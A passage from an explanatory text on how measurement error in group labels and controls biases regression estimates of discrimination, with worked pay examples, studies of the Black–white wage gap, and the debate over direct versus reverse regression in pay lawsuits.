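| Small-business loan approval, Black applicants | Random labels | 2.3 points | 1.3 points | 43% too small | Many non-Black applicants labelled Black |
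| Car insurance premium, Black voters | Most likely race | $2.66 | $3.42 | 29% too large | Labels and premiums both depend on ZIP code |
| Car insurance premium, Hispanic voters | Most likely race | $3.55 | $3.32 | 6% too small | Mixing, largely offset by errors related to premiums |
| Mortgage rate, Black borrowers | Regression on probabilities | 14.1 basis points | 26.4 basis points | 87% too large | Probabilities related to credit and income |
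| Mortgage rate, Hispanic borrowers | Regression on probabilities | 19.0 basis points | 29.7 basis points | 56% too large | Probabilities related to credit and income |
| Simulated ad delivery, Black users | Labels with a 50% threshold | 10 points | 3.3 points | 67% too small | Half of those labelled Black were not Black |

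## Why a noisy measure of qualifications adjusts for too little

A noisy control removes only part of a legitimate difference between groups, so a regression can show a gap where there is no discrimination.

### The under-adjustment formula

Suppose pay rises by b for each unit of true qualification, and the average qualification is m units higher in group A than in group B. Let a be the true gap, or how much more A workers earn than equally qualified B workers. The raw gap in average pay is then a + b·m.

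The analyst has only a test score, which equals true qualification plus classical error, so the groups' average scores also differ by m. But noise weakens the relationship between scores and pay, as it did for skin tone, so within each group pay rises by only r·b per point of score, where r is the within-group reliability, the share of the score's variance within each group that comes from true qualification.

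To adjust for the score, least squares multiplies this slope by the difference in average scores and subtracts the result from the raw gap:

adjusted gap = (a + b·m) − (r·b)·m = a + (1 − r)·b·m

If b is $5,000, m is 1 and r is 0.7, an accurate measure would remove $5,000 from the raw gap, but the score removes only $3,500. With no discrimination, the regression still shows a gap of $1,500.

Suppose average qualification is 10 in group A and 9 in group B, and a worker from each group scores 10. The best guess of the A worker's true qualification is 10. The B worker scored a point above the group's average, and part of that point is probably luck, so the best guess of that worker's true qualification is 9.7. An employer who pays strictly by true qualification will, on average, pay A workers $1,500 more than B workers with the same score.

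The within-group reliability is usually lower than the reliability in a test's manual, because differences between groups add to the true variance in the whole population. Accurate controls lower it further, as they did for the skin-tone score. If these controls predict half of the test score's variance within each group, a reliability of 0.7 falls to 0.4. The bias may not grow, because the controls may also reduce the difference m that remains between the groups.

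The formula assumes that the employer rewards true qualification. If the employer instead sets pay from the recorded score, the score is the right control and this bias does not arise. This distinction is central to Arthur Goldberger's work on pay discrimination.

Under-adjustment also affects comparisons outside the labor market. Studies of the Black–white gap in children's test scores often control for family income in the year of the test. Rothstein and Wozny (2012) point out that one year's income is a poor measure of what a family can spend and invest over time. Controlling for it therefore overstates the gap between Black and white children whose families have the same long-run income.

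### When the bias has the opposite sign

*Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, by Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, shows that with classical error the adjusted gap lies between the raw gap and the gap that an accurate control would give. If B workers are less qualified on average, noise makes the estimated gap against them too large. If they are more qualified, m is negative and the estimated gap is too small. With m = −1 and the other figures as before, a true gap of $2,000 would appear as $500, and a true gap of $1,000 as a $500 advantage for B.

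The sign can also be wrong in the other direction. If B workers are less qualified on average but the employer pays them $1,000 more than equally qualified A workers, the regression shows a $500 gap against them. Brunner and Austin (2009) simulated a case of this kind in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, and nearly every sample gave a statistically significant coefficient with the wrong sign.

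The direction of the bias may depend on the other controls. Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, studied Americans who took the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a test of verbal and mathematical skills, as teenagers or young adults. Black people in the sample had about three-quarters of a year less education than white people. But among men with the same AFQT score, Black men had about a year more education than white men. Noise in recorded schooling therefore tends to enlarge the estimated wage gap if schooling is the only control, and to shrink it if the regression also includes the AFQT score.

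### Errors in both the label and the control

Now suppose the true gap is $2,000 and the group label also contains errors. As in the loan example, 20% of workers belong to B, and the label has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that true qualification has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and mislabelled workers are typical of their true group.

The raw gap is $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000. Mislabelling multiplies it by the attenuation factor of 0.728, which gives $5,094. Mislabelling also reduces the difference in average scores from 1 to 0.728.

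The slope changes too. Each labelled group contains members of both true groups, who differ in average score and average pay. The effect depends on the share of B members times the share of A members in each labelled group, which averages 0.0785 across workers. This mixing adds 0.0785 to the variance of scores within the labelled groups and $7,000 × 0.0785 = $549 to the covariance of scores and pay. A reliability of 0.7 implies a noise variance of 0.429, so the slope with both errors is

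(5,000 + 549) / (1 + 0.429 + 0.0785) = $3,682 per point

The adjusted gap is the raw gap minus the slope times the difference in average scores, or $5,094 − $3,682 × 0.728 = $2,414. The table gives the same calculation for each combination of errors.

| Errors | Raw gap | Difference in average score | Pay per point of score | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
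| Label only | $5,094 | 0.728 | $5,146 | $1,350 |
| Score only | $7,000 | 1 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Both | $5,094 | 0.728 | $3,682 | $2,414 |

When both errors are present, the estimate is closer to the truth than with either one alone, but only by accident. For these error rates and this difference in qualifications, the estimate equals $1,035 plus 0.69 times the true gap. An employer who does not discriminate appears to underpay B workers by $1,035, while a true gap of $5,000 appears as about $4,480. The estimate is correct only if the true gap is about $3,340.

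Correcting only one of the errors can therefore make the estimate worse. An auditor who replaced the inferred label with accurate records but kept the noisy score would move the estimate from $2,414 to $3,500, further from the true $2,000. If B workers were instead one unit more qualified than A workers, both errors would shrink the estimated gap, from $2,000 to about $345.

### False positives in large samples

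Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate how a noisy control affects significance tests with the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and neither affects the other. In a simulated summer of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the analysis with heat ratings found a spurious relationship 92% of the time.

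A single question in a psychological survey typically has a reliability of 0.4, while researchers usually consider 0.8 acceptable for a full scale. Even a reliability of 0.8 gives little protection against false positives in a large sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the false-positive rate when the control has a correlation of only 0.2 with both the predictor and the outcome. With 30,000 people, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 25% of the time at a reliability of 0.8, and 76% of the time at 0.4.

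More data makes the problem worse because the bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks. The next table shows this for the pay example with accurate group records, no discrimination and a score with a reliability of 0.7. It assumes pay has a standard deviation of $15,000 among equally qualified workers.

| Number of workers | Average estimated gap | Standard error | Chance of a statistically significant gap |
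|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1,500 | $2,840 | 8% |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | $1,270 | 22% |
| 5,000 | $1,500 | $570 | 75% |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $400 | 96% |

Brunner and Austin prove that when a control is measured with error, the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the sample grows, except in special cases such as a control unrelated to the variable under test. They confirmed the pattern in 75 million simulated datasets. A large employer that does not discriminate would therefore almost certainly fail a test that controls for a noisy measure of qualifications, while a small one would usually pass. In a comparison without controls, by contrast, random errors in a two-group label do not create a gap where none exists.

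If group records are accurate, a noisier control always makes false positives more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, usually between 0.3 and 0.7, and became rarer as reliability approached zero. But they gave the predictor and the control the same reliability, so noise obscured every relationship when reliability was very low. Their result therefore does not apply to most discrimination regressions.

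Brunner and Austin describe a policy dispute over the same bias. In early evaluations of Head Start, the US preschool program for poor children, children who attended a summer-only version did worse on an educational test than children who had not attended, even after controls for socioeconomic status. This suggested that the program was harmful. Critics replied that the measure of socioeconomic status was noisy, so controlling for it could not fully remove the differences between the two groups of families. Later analyses that allowed for the noise ruled out harm, although researchers still disagreed about whether the program had helped.

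### Why a stable coefficient is weak reassurance

Pei and colleagues warn that adding a control may barely change a coefficient only because the control is poorly measured. Analysts often check an estimate this way, and if the coefficient hardly moves, they conclude that the new variable does not explain the gap.

Suppose B workers earn $5,000 less than A workers, entirely because of a difference in skill. The analyst's only measure of skill is a vague survey question with a within-group reliability of 0.1. Adding it to the regression reduces the gap from $5,000 to $4,500. The gap looks robust, although an accurate measure of skill would eliminate it.

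Pei and colleagues recommend making the noisy variable the outcome and regressing it on group membership. This is a balancing test, commonly used to check whether the groups in an experiment are comparable. Noise in an outcome does not bias the estimate, so the regression shows the full one-unit difference in skill on average. With 1,000 workers and the same group shares and spread of pay as before, that difference is about four times its standard error, while the $500 change in the pay gap is only about 2.5 times its own. Pei and colleagues also observe that researchers usually judge such changes by eye without testing them.

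The balancing test can show that the groups differ in skill, but not that skill affects pay or how much of the pay gap it explains. Pei and colleagues also caution against assuming that the regression with the extra control gives the better estimate. If several relevant variables are missing, adding a noisy measure of one of them does not necessarily reduce the bias.

### Test scores and the Black–white wage gap

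Economists have debated under-adjustment most closely in studies that use AFQT scores to control for skill. Lang and Manove report the following gaps in log wages for the younger men in their sample, most of whom were still in school when they took the test.

| Controls, in addition to age | Black–white gap in log wages |
|---|---|
| None | −0.36 |
| Education | −0.29 |
| AFQT score | −0.11 |
| Education and AFQT score | −0.16 |

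The AFQT score alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap. Results like this had persuaded many labor economists that most of the gap arises before men enter the labor market.

Bollinger (2003), in *Measurement Error in Human Capital and the Black-White Wage Gap*, argues that even the smaller gap is overstated. He treats the AFQT score as a noisy proxy for human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive. His sensitivity analysis suggests that a regression with an accurate measure of human capital would be unlikely to show Black workers earning less than comparable white workers.

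The data alone allow a wide range of answers. According to Junker, Schofield and Taylor (2012), in *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis*, Bollinger's bounds on the Black–white difference in log wages run from −0.07 to 1.26 for men and from 0.04 to 1.39 for women. When a single control is noisy, one end of such a range assumes no error in that control, and the other assumes as much error as the data permit. The upper limits imply, implausibly, that Black workers earn more than three times as much as equally skilled white workers.

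Under the under-adjustment formula, the remaining gap depends heavily on the score's reliability. Among Lang and Manove's younger men, controlling for the AFQT score reduces the gap by 0.25. If the score's within-group reliability is 0.9, an error-free measure would reduce it by 0.25/0.9 = 0.28, leaving a gap of −0.08. At 0.8 the remaining gap is −0.05, and at 0.7 it is practically zero. The relevant reliability is that of the score as a measure of human capital, which may be much lower than its test-retest reliability.

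But error in the AFQT may not be classical. Black, Haviland and colleagues note in *Why Do Minority Men Earn Less?* that the test misses traits such as computer skills, persistence and the ability to work with others. They also discuss the concern that it may understate the skills of Black test takers. If it does, average scores differ by more than average skills, and the regression can remove too much of the pay gap. In the pay example, if scores differed by 1.5 points when true qualifications differed by 1, the adjustment would be $3,500 × 1.5 = $5,250. An employer that treated both groups equally would appear to favor B by $250.

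Junker and colleagues could estimate the noise directly because they had people's answers to individual test questions from a 1992 literacy survey. Their statistical model treats literacy as unobserved. Among men working full time, the Black–white gap in log wages was −0.366 without a control for literacy, −0.144 with the usual test score, and −0.094 after allowing for the score's noise. These figures imply a within-group reliability of about 0.82 by the under-adjustment formula. That reliability is respectable, yet the gap with the usual score was about 50% larger than the corrected one. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.033, so a clear gap remained. Among never-married women, the gap fell from −0.049 to −0.012, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

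In a second analysis, the correction changed the conclusion. Junker and colleagues compared four-year college enrollment among young people with the same mathematics skills. When they used the ordinary test score, Black men had about 21% lower odds of enrolling than white men, and Black and white women had equal odds. When they allowed for noise in the score, Black and white men had almost equal odds, and Black women had about 29% higher odds than white women. The ordinary score had adjusted for too little of the difference in skills, which hid the higher enrollment of Black women.

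### Misreported education and experience

Census data have no test scores, so studies based on the census usually control for education and work experience. Because the census does not record work experience, analysts calculate potential experience as age minus years of schooling minus 6, which assumes that people have worked continuously since leaving school.

Huff (2012), in *Measurement Error and the Black-White Wage Differential*, compared potential experience with the hours people had actually worked, using two surveys that interviewed the same people over many years. Among high school dropouts with about 30 years of potential experience, Black men had worked about seven years less than white men, but the difference was negligible among college graduates.

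This error is not classical, because its average differs by race. Suppose Black and white men both average 15 years of potential experience, but white men have worked an average of 15 years and Black men 13. If each year of work raises pay by 3%, the two-year difference explains a pay gap of about 6%. Controlling for potential experience removes none of that gap, because average potential experience is the same in both groups. In Huff's census sample, Black and white men had very similar average potential experience.

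Some education reports were also wrong. Huff compared reported degrees with years of enrollment and estimated that 4.1% of Black men and 1.2% of white men who reported a college degree did not have one. He then used the surveys to correct both education and experience for men aged 22 to 44 in the 2000 census. The Black–white pay gap fell from about 34% to 20% or less, mostly because of the correction to experience. Huff could not check the census answers themselves, so he had to assume that people misreport education as much in the census as in the surveys.

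Errors in reported education also matter when an analyst studies only college graduates, because restricting the sample is another way of controlling for education. Black and colleagues examined men who reported a degree in the 1990 census and were included in the Census Bureau's detailed follow-up survey of graduates. Of those who reported a bachelor's degree in the census, 7.4% said in the survey that they had no degree. Such errors were more common among minority men, and the men without degrees had lower earnings on average. The table gives each group's wage gap from white men in log points, where 0.10 is roughly 10%.

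| Group | Reported a degree in the census | Also eligible for and answered the survey | Also confirmed the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.170 |
| Hispanic men | 0.193 | 0.154 | 0.119 |
| Asian men | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

The change from the first column to the second reflects who took part in the survey. The third column excludes men without degrees, which lowers the gap from the second column by about a third for Asian men but only 4% for Black men. The survey may slightly overstate the errors, because some graduates apparently denied having a degree to avoid taking part.

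### Controls that reflect discrimination

Measuring a control more accurately helps only if the control belongs in the regression. Suppose an employer places B workers one job grade lower than equally qualified A workers. Pay rises by $5,000 with each grade and is the same for everyone within a grade. The lower placement costs each B worker $5,000, but a regression that controls for the exact grade shows no pay gap.

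If the grade data have a reliability of 0.7, the regression shows a gap of $1,500. The arithmetic is the same as for the test score, but here correcting for the noise would reduce the estimate to zero, moving it further from the $5,000 that discrimination cost B workers.

Jung and colleagues illustrate this problem, included-variable bias, with the diploma requirement in *Griggs* and with redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods. A regression that controlled for the borrower's neighborhood would find no racial difference, because lenders used the neighborhood to discriminate.

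Black and colleagues leave occupation and experience out of their wage comparisons because employers may assign minority men to lower-ranking jobs or lay them off more often, so both variables could reflect discrimination. Huff controls for experience but acknowledges that an adjusted gap of zero would rule out only unequal pay for equally skilled workers. Discrimination could still occur through layoffs, promotions or access to schooling. His lower estimate implies that differences in work history explain more of the pay gap than earlier studies suggested, but it does not show why those differences exist.

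Controlling for education can mislead in either direction. If Black students leave school early because they expect employers to discriminate, the control hides part of the harm. Lang and Manove argue that among people with similar test scores, Black workers instead get more education than white workers. In their model, employers find it harder to judge the productivity of Black applicants and so rely more on their education, which gives Black workers more reason to stay in school.

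Suppose employers pay each Black worker what they would pay an equally able white worker with one year less education, and Black workers respond by staying in school a year longer. Black and white workers of equal ability then earn the same, and a regression that controls only for ability shows no gap. But the Black workers needed an extra year of school to earn it. Controlling for education as well reveals this difference, so Lang and Manove conclude that analysts should control for both. In their data, adding education to the AFQT score widened the gap from −0.11 to −0.16.

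Lower-quality schooling is another possible reason for this larger gap. If Black students learn less on average in a year of school, years of education overstate their skills relative to those of white students. Lang and Manove added measures such as teachers' pay and qualifications, library books and dropout rates, and the gap hardly changed. These measures may also be noisy, so the stable gap is weaker evidence against this explanation than it appears.

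Noise in the AFQT score is less likely to explain the whole gap when the regression also controls for education. Adding the score to a regression that already includes education reduces the gap from −0.29 to −0.16. An accurate measure of skill would eliminate the gap only if the score's reliability within groups, after adjusting for education, were as low as about 0.45, compared with 0.69 when the score is the only control besides age.

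Jung and colleagues propose a way to limit included-variable bias when decision-makers have a clear, measurable goal. The analyst uses all the recorded information to predict the outcome that should guide the decision, then controls only for that prediction. A characteristic affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, in which officers could frisk people they suspected of carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of white pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians.

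Before any adjustment, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of white pedestrians of being frisked. Controlling for everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced the ratio to about 1.2. But controlling only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon gave a substantially larger disparity. An estimated 2.7% of stopped white pedestrians were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black pedestrians.

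The two regressions can both be right. Using the same data, Jung and colleagues simulated officers who ignored race but relied on circumstances that were poor guides to whether someone had a weapon. The regression with every control showed almost no racial difference, which was correct as a test of whether officers treated people differently because of race. But Black pedestrians' odds of being frisked were 1.6 times those of white pedestrians with the same risk of carrying a weapon, and the regression that controlled only for estimated risk recovered this disparity.

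The estimated risk is also an imperfect measure, but its errors do not necessarily cause under-adjustment. If the estimates are calibrated for each race, controlling for them removes the average effect of risk. But analysts can check calibration directly only for people officers frisked. Officers may have reacted to behavior they did not record, so the people they did not frisk may have been less risky than the model predicts. In a sensitivity analysis, Jung and colleagues found that the disparities persisted even if such hidden differences were substantial.

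## Direct and reverse regression in pay discrimination cases

In the late 1970s and 1980s, under-adjustment became an argument in lawsuits over pay. Plaintiffs presented regressions showing that women earned less than men with the same recorded qualifications. Harry Roberts and other critics replied that recorded qualifications are crude stand-ins for productivity, so the regressions could show discrimination where there was none. Instead of the usual direct regression, which compares the pay of equally qualified men and women, they proposed reverse regression, which compares the qualifications of men and women who are paid the same.

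Direct and reverse comparisons can give opposite results, although one might expect that if women earn less than equally qualified men, they are also more qualified than equally paid men. Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, reproduces an example from the 1960 census, tabulated by Hashimoto and Kochin. The table shows a selection of these figures, which are for men aged 25 and over.

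| | White men | Non-white men |
|---|---|---|
| **Median income, by schooling** | | |
| 8 years | $3,981 | $2,900 |
| 4 years of high school | $5,529 | $3,735 |
| 4 or more years of college | $7,779 | $4,840 |
| **Median years of schooling, by income** | | |
| $3,000–4,000 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| $6,000–7,000 | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| $10,000 or more | 14.0 | 12.8 |

At every level of schooling, white men had higher incomes than non-white men, which suggests discrimination against non-white men. But at every level of income, white men also had more schooling, which suggests discrimination against white men. Hashimoto and Kochin called this a riddle and attributed it to measurement error. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found the same pattern in 1976 faculty salaries at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, but they had also published about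 two more articles in five years than women with the same salary.

### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose that, on average, men at a company earn $5,000 more than women and score one point higher on a test of qualifications. Among workers of the same sex, pay rises by $3,500 per point, and the scores explain 70% of the variance in pay.

Direct regression subtracts $3,500 from the raw gap for the one-point difference in scores, leaving an adjusted gap of $1,500 in favor of men.

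Reverse regression uses the slope of score on pay among workers of the same sex. The product of this slope and the direct slope is the share of variance explained, which is 0.7. Since the direct slope is $3,500 per point, the reverse slope is 0.7/3,500, or 0.2 points per $1,000. The $5,000 pay gap between men and women therefore predicts a score gap of one point, which equals the actual gap. Men and women with the same pay have the same average score, so reverse regression shows no discrimination.

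Goldberger converts the reverse result into units of pay so that the two can be compared. Let s be the rise in pay per point of score among workers of the same sex, m the men's lead in average score, and R² the share of the variance in pay within each sex that the score explains. Then

direct estimate = raw gap − s·m

reverse estimate = raw gap − s·m / R²

Reverse regression subtracts more from the raw pay gap than direct regression does because it divides the adjustment, s·m, by R², so it subtracts more when the scores explain less about pay. If the raw gap falls between s·m and s·m/R², men earn more than equally qualified women and are also more qualified than equally paid women, as in the Illinois data. With an R² of 0.25, the top of that range is four times the bottom, so this pattern should be common where qualifications predict pay poorly.

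### The Chicago bank

In the best-known application, *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination*, Conway and Roberts (1983) studied the 1976 salaries of 274 employees of a Chicago bank, using six variables based on education, experience, seniority and age. Direct regression gave a gap of 0.148 in log salary, so men earned about 16% more than women with the same recorded qualifications.

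For the reverse regression, Conway and Roberts combined the six variables into a single index, weighting each by its coefficient in the direct regression. They then regressed the index on log salary and sex. The result, converted into pay, was a male premium of only 0.031, or about 3%.

The raw gap was 0.203, and direct regression subtracted 0.054 from it for men's better qualifications. The index explained about 32% of the variance in log salary within each sex, so by the formulas above, reverse regression subtracted 0.054/0.316 = 0.171 instead.

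Conway and Roberts described the reverse result as a near standoff between men and women, but the estimate is imprecise. Only 37 of the employees were women. If the 0.316 is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reverse estimate runs from about −0.09 to 0.16, which includes both zero and the direct estimate.

Employers' lawyers had reason to welcome reverse regression, which usually found less discrimination and sometimes found discrimination against men. Goldberger notes that defendants had already used it in court. Even weak technical objections to a regression can affect the outcome of a case. In *The Use and Misuse of Econometric Evidence in Employment Discrimination*, Hersch and Bullock studied 78 employment discrimination cases and found that plaintiffs were less likely to win at trial when critiques of the sample size, statistical significance or similar issues came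 up, even if the critiques were spurious.

### Noisy measures and imperfect proxies

Goldberger showed that whether direct regression overstates discrimination depends on how the recorded qualifications are related to what the employer knows. Advocates of reverse regression had reasonably assumed that employers know more about their workers than a dataset records, but it does not follow, as they concluded, that direct regression must overstate discrimination.

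Either of two employers could have produced the data in the test-score example. The first pays $5,000 for each unit of true qualification and ignores sex. Men are one unit more qualified on average, and the test score measures true qualification with a reliability of 0.7 within each sex. By the under-adjustment formula, direct regression shows a false gap of $1,500, while reverse regression correctly shows none.

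The second employer pays $3,500 per point of the recorded score, plus an amount that depends on an interview. The data do not include the interview, but men and women with the same score do equally well in it on average. This employer also pays every man an extra $1,500. The raw gap is again $5,000. If the interview accounts for 30% of the variance in pay within each sex, the scores again explain the other 70%.

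| | True gap | Direct estimate | Reverse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer (score is a noisy measure) | $0 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Second employer (score is an imperfect proxy) | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

In both cases the score is imperfectly correlated with the employer's assessment of productivity. For the first employer, the score equals the true value plus random error. For the second, the score is one cause of the assessment, and another cause is missing from the data. Goldberger writes that much of the literature had confused the two cases.

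At the first company, men are still 0.3 units more qualified on average than women with the same score, so controlling for the score does not remove the whole difference in qualifications. At the second, the employer judges men and women with the same score to be equally productive on average, so the missing interview adds only random variation to pay.

Direct regression is therefore unbiased for the second employer only because interview performance is unrelated to sex among people with the same score. If the two were related, leaving out the interview would cause omitted-variable bias. In *14.662 Recitation 10*, a set of teaching slides on Goldberger's paper, Hull (2015) warns that neither regression can be trusted when men and women differ in productivity in ways the data do not capture.

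A larger sample would not show which employer produced the data, since the averages, variances and correlations are the same. Dempster (1988), in *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science*, uses a Bayesian model to conclude more generally that any statistical estimate of discrimination has to be adjusted using knowledge from outside the data. Here, the analyst would need to know how the company sets pay.

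Birnbaum proposed a stricter standard of proof, under which an analyst must show both that women earn less than equally qualified men and that women are more qualified than equally paid men. Under this rule, the second employer would not be found to discriminate, despite paying men $1,500 extra. Goldberger gives an example in which two qualifications cause productivity and the true male premium is 1 unit of pay. Direct regression recovers this premium exactly, while reverse regression shows men underpaid by 1.5 units.

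### Random variation in pay

Even when qualifications are measured with noise, reverse regression is unbiased only if pay is an exact function of productivity and sex. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, explains that the method is appealing because it moves the badly measured variable to the left-hand side of the regression, where random noise causes no bias. But pay then moves to the right-hand side, where any part of it unrelated to productivity acts like measurement error and weakens the estimated relationship between pay and qualifications.

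The next table shows the effect for the first employer, who does not discriminate, when pay also varies at random among equally qualified workers.

| Standard deviation of pay among equally qualified workers | Variance in pay explained by score | Direct estimate | Reverse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70% | $1,500 | $0 |
| $2,500 | 56% | $1,500 | −$1,250 |
| $5,000 | 35% | $1,500 | −$5,000 |
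| $15,000 | 7% | $1,500 | −$45,000 |

In every row, the true gap of zero either lies between the two estimates or equals the reverse regression estimate. With one noisy qualification on which men score higher, direct regression gives an upper limit on the male premium and reverse regression gives a lower limit. Hull points out that the limits are closer together when men and women have more similar qualifications. In the last row, which uses the spread of pay from the earlier table of false positives, the lower limit is too far from zero to be useful.

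Researchers disagreed about how much of pay is random in this sense. In a 1982 report that Goldberger quotes, Dempster was "somewhat skeptical" that employers assess a worker's productivity as well as they can and then add a random amount to the salary. But salaries also depend on outside offers, negotiating skill and the state of the budget in the year of a raise. This variation can bias the reverse estimate even if the employer does not intend it.

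### Several noisy qualifications

Most studies control for more than one qualification. Abowd, Abowd and Killingsworth, who did not advocate reverse regression, suggested in 1983 that direct and reverse regression would still provide upper and lower limits on discrimination in such studies, but Goldberger constructed a counterexample.

Suppose pay rises by $1,000 for each unit of either of two true qualifications, and the employer pays men $1,000 more than equally qualified women. On average, men have 1 more unit of the first qualification and 2 more units of the second. The raw pay gap is $1,000 + $1,000 + $2,000 = $4,000. Pay has no random variation, which is the most favorable case for reverse regression.

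The data contain a noisy measure of each qualification. Within each sex, the first true qualification has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and both measures have a noise variance of 1. The reliabilities are therefore 2/3 and 1/2. The qualifications and the errors are all uncorrelated within each sex, so the direct regression multiplies each $1,000 coefficient by the reliability of its measure. Pay appears to rise by $667 per unit of the first measure and $500 per unit of the second.

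The direct adjustment is $667 × 1 + $500 × 2 = $1,667, which leaves a gap of $2,333. The index of measured qualifications explains 61% of the variance in pay within each sex, so reverse regression subtracts $1,667/0.611 = $2,727, which leaves a gap of $1,273. Both estimates exceed the true premium of $1,000.

Reverse regression adjusts too little here because it multiplies the whole adjustment by a single factor, about 1.64. The adjustment should be multiplied by 1.5 for the first qualification and by 2 for the second, and most of the men's advantage is in the second. If the men instead led by 3 units in the first qualification and were equal to women in the second, the same factor would be too large, and the reverse estimate would be $727.

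Running a separate reverse regression for each qualification does not help. In Goldberger's example, the first qualification gives a male premium of $2,500 and the second gives a female premium of $2,000. Kamalich and Polachek, two economists who favored reverse regression, suggested controlling for the other qualifications in each regression, which changes the estimates to $1,750 and zero.

### Testing the model behind reverse regression

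Goldberger found only one model with several worker qualifications in which reverse regression gives the right answer. In this model, the employer forms a single assessment of each worker and bases pay only on it, apart from any premium for men. Every recorded qualification is a noisy indicator of that assessment. Roberts had described qualifications in much this way, recommending that analysts think of even years of education simply as a proxy for productivity.

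If the model is correct, men and women with the same pay differ in the employer's assessment only by the amount that offsets the male premium. Each qualification reflects this same difference, so the separate reverse regressions should all give the same estimate of the premium, apart from sampling error. Goldberger tested this on data from the Chicago bank and on a national sample from the 1976 Panel Study of Income Dynamics that Kamalich and Polachek had analyzed. In the table, positive numbers are premiums for men or white workers, in log pay. The last column gives the value that the test statistic would exceed only 5% of the time if the model were correct.

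| Comparison | Direct estimate | Range of separate reverse estimates | Reverse estimate from combined index | Test statistic | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, men and women | 0.148 | −1.07 to 1.54 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| National sample, men and women | 0.351 | −0.95 to 0.50 | 0.26 | 172 | 6.0 |
| National sample, white and Black workers | 0.133 | −0.79 to 0.31 | −0.31 | 122 | 6.0 |

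The test clearly rejects the model for the national sample. Among workers of the same sex, those with more schooling or more experience tended to earn more. If both variables reflected a single assessment, men would be ahead in both or behind in both. But men had about 4.6 more years of experience than women and 0.3 fewer years of schooling. Kamalich and Polachek had concluded from their reverse regressions that there was no clear-cut discrimination in the economy as a whole, and some evidence of discrimination in favor of Black workers. Goldberger called those regressions useless for assessing discrimination. He described his own results as tentative, and he had to reconstruct some of the data from rounded figures.

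The test does not reject the model for the bank, since a statistic of 6.8 or more would occur about a quarter of the time if the model were correct. But this is weak support for the 3% estimate. The six separate estimates range from men earning about a third as much as comparable women to men earning more than four times as much, and with only 37 women in the sample, even differences this large could be due to chance. Goldberger also had doubts about the bank regression, which included the square of seniority but not seniority itself.

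Passing the test, even in a large sample, would not establish that the reverse estimate was right, because random variation in pay biases all the separate estimates downward by the same amount, so they would still agree. Nor does failing the test show that direct regression is right. The example with two noisy qualifications would fail, and its direct estimate was more than twice the true premium.

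Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied Goldberger's approach to faculty salaries at a large university. They obtained 11 estimates of discrimination, which were statistically inconsistent with one another and with the estimate from the combined index, and concluded that reverse regression did not give an unbiased estimate. Ferber and Green (1982), in *Traditional or Reverse Sex Discrimination?*, had earlier used direct regression to study faculty hired by the University of Illinois between 1975 and 1979. They found that the university paid women about $2,200 less than men with similar degrees, experience, publications and honors in the same field. Even if the reverse model is rejected, the $2,200 estimate may still reflect under-adjustment, because publication counts are a noisy measure of scholarship.

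Williams calls direct and reverse regression somewhat "out of style" among economists, because researchers can rarely assemble data on every characteristic that affects productivity.

### Equal qualifications for equal pay as a standard of fairness

Conway and Roberts also defended reverse regression on ethical grounds. They argued that whether equally paid men and women are equally qualified is a legitimate question of fairness, whatever process generated the data. Goldberger's models do not refute this argument, because they concern how well each regression estimates the premium an employer pays to men.

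Millsap and Taylor (1996), in *Latent Variable Models in the Investigation of Salary Discrimination*, treat the disagreement as one about how to define fair pay. They call pay fair in the true sense if employees with the same true merit have the same distribution of salaries in each group, and fair in the observed sense if this holds for employees with the same measured merit. A third definition compares the merit of employees with the same salary, and it generally conflicts with the other two.

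The conflict is unavoidable when men and women differ in average measured qualifications and those qualifications do not fully explain pay. In the test-score example, equally qualified men and women have equal average pay only if the raw pay gap is $3,500, while equally paid men and women have equal average qualifications only if the gap is $5,000. Raising every woman's pay by $1,500 would satisfy the first standard, but men would then score 0.3 points higher on average than women with the same pay.

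An employer that ignores sex can violate either standard. The first employer, which pays only for true qualification, violates the direct standard because the test is noisy. If the second employer stopped paying men the extra $1,500 and paid only for scores and interviews, it would violate the reverse standard and could comply only by restoring the premium.

Another disadvantage of the reverse standard is that random variation in pay enlarges the raw gap it requires, but does not change the raw gap that the direct standard permits. If the first employer's pay had a standard deviation of $15,000 among equally qualified workers, men would have to earn $50,000 more than women on average for equally paid men and women to have the same scores, although the men's better qualifications are worth only $5,000.

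## Using a noisy protected attribute to correct a prediction model

In a pay lawsuit, the coefficient on sex is what matters. A lender building a model to predict repayment is instead concerned that the coefficients on address, income and other features may partly reflect race. Race can serve as a control in that regression, but if the race variable is noisy, the regression under-adjusts for race, just as a pay regression under-adjusts for noisy qualifications.

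### Including race so that other features do not stand in for it

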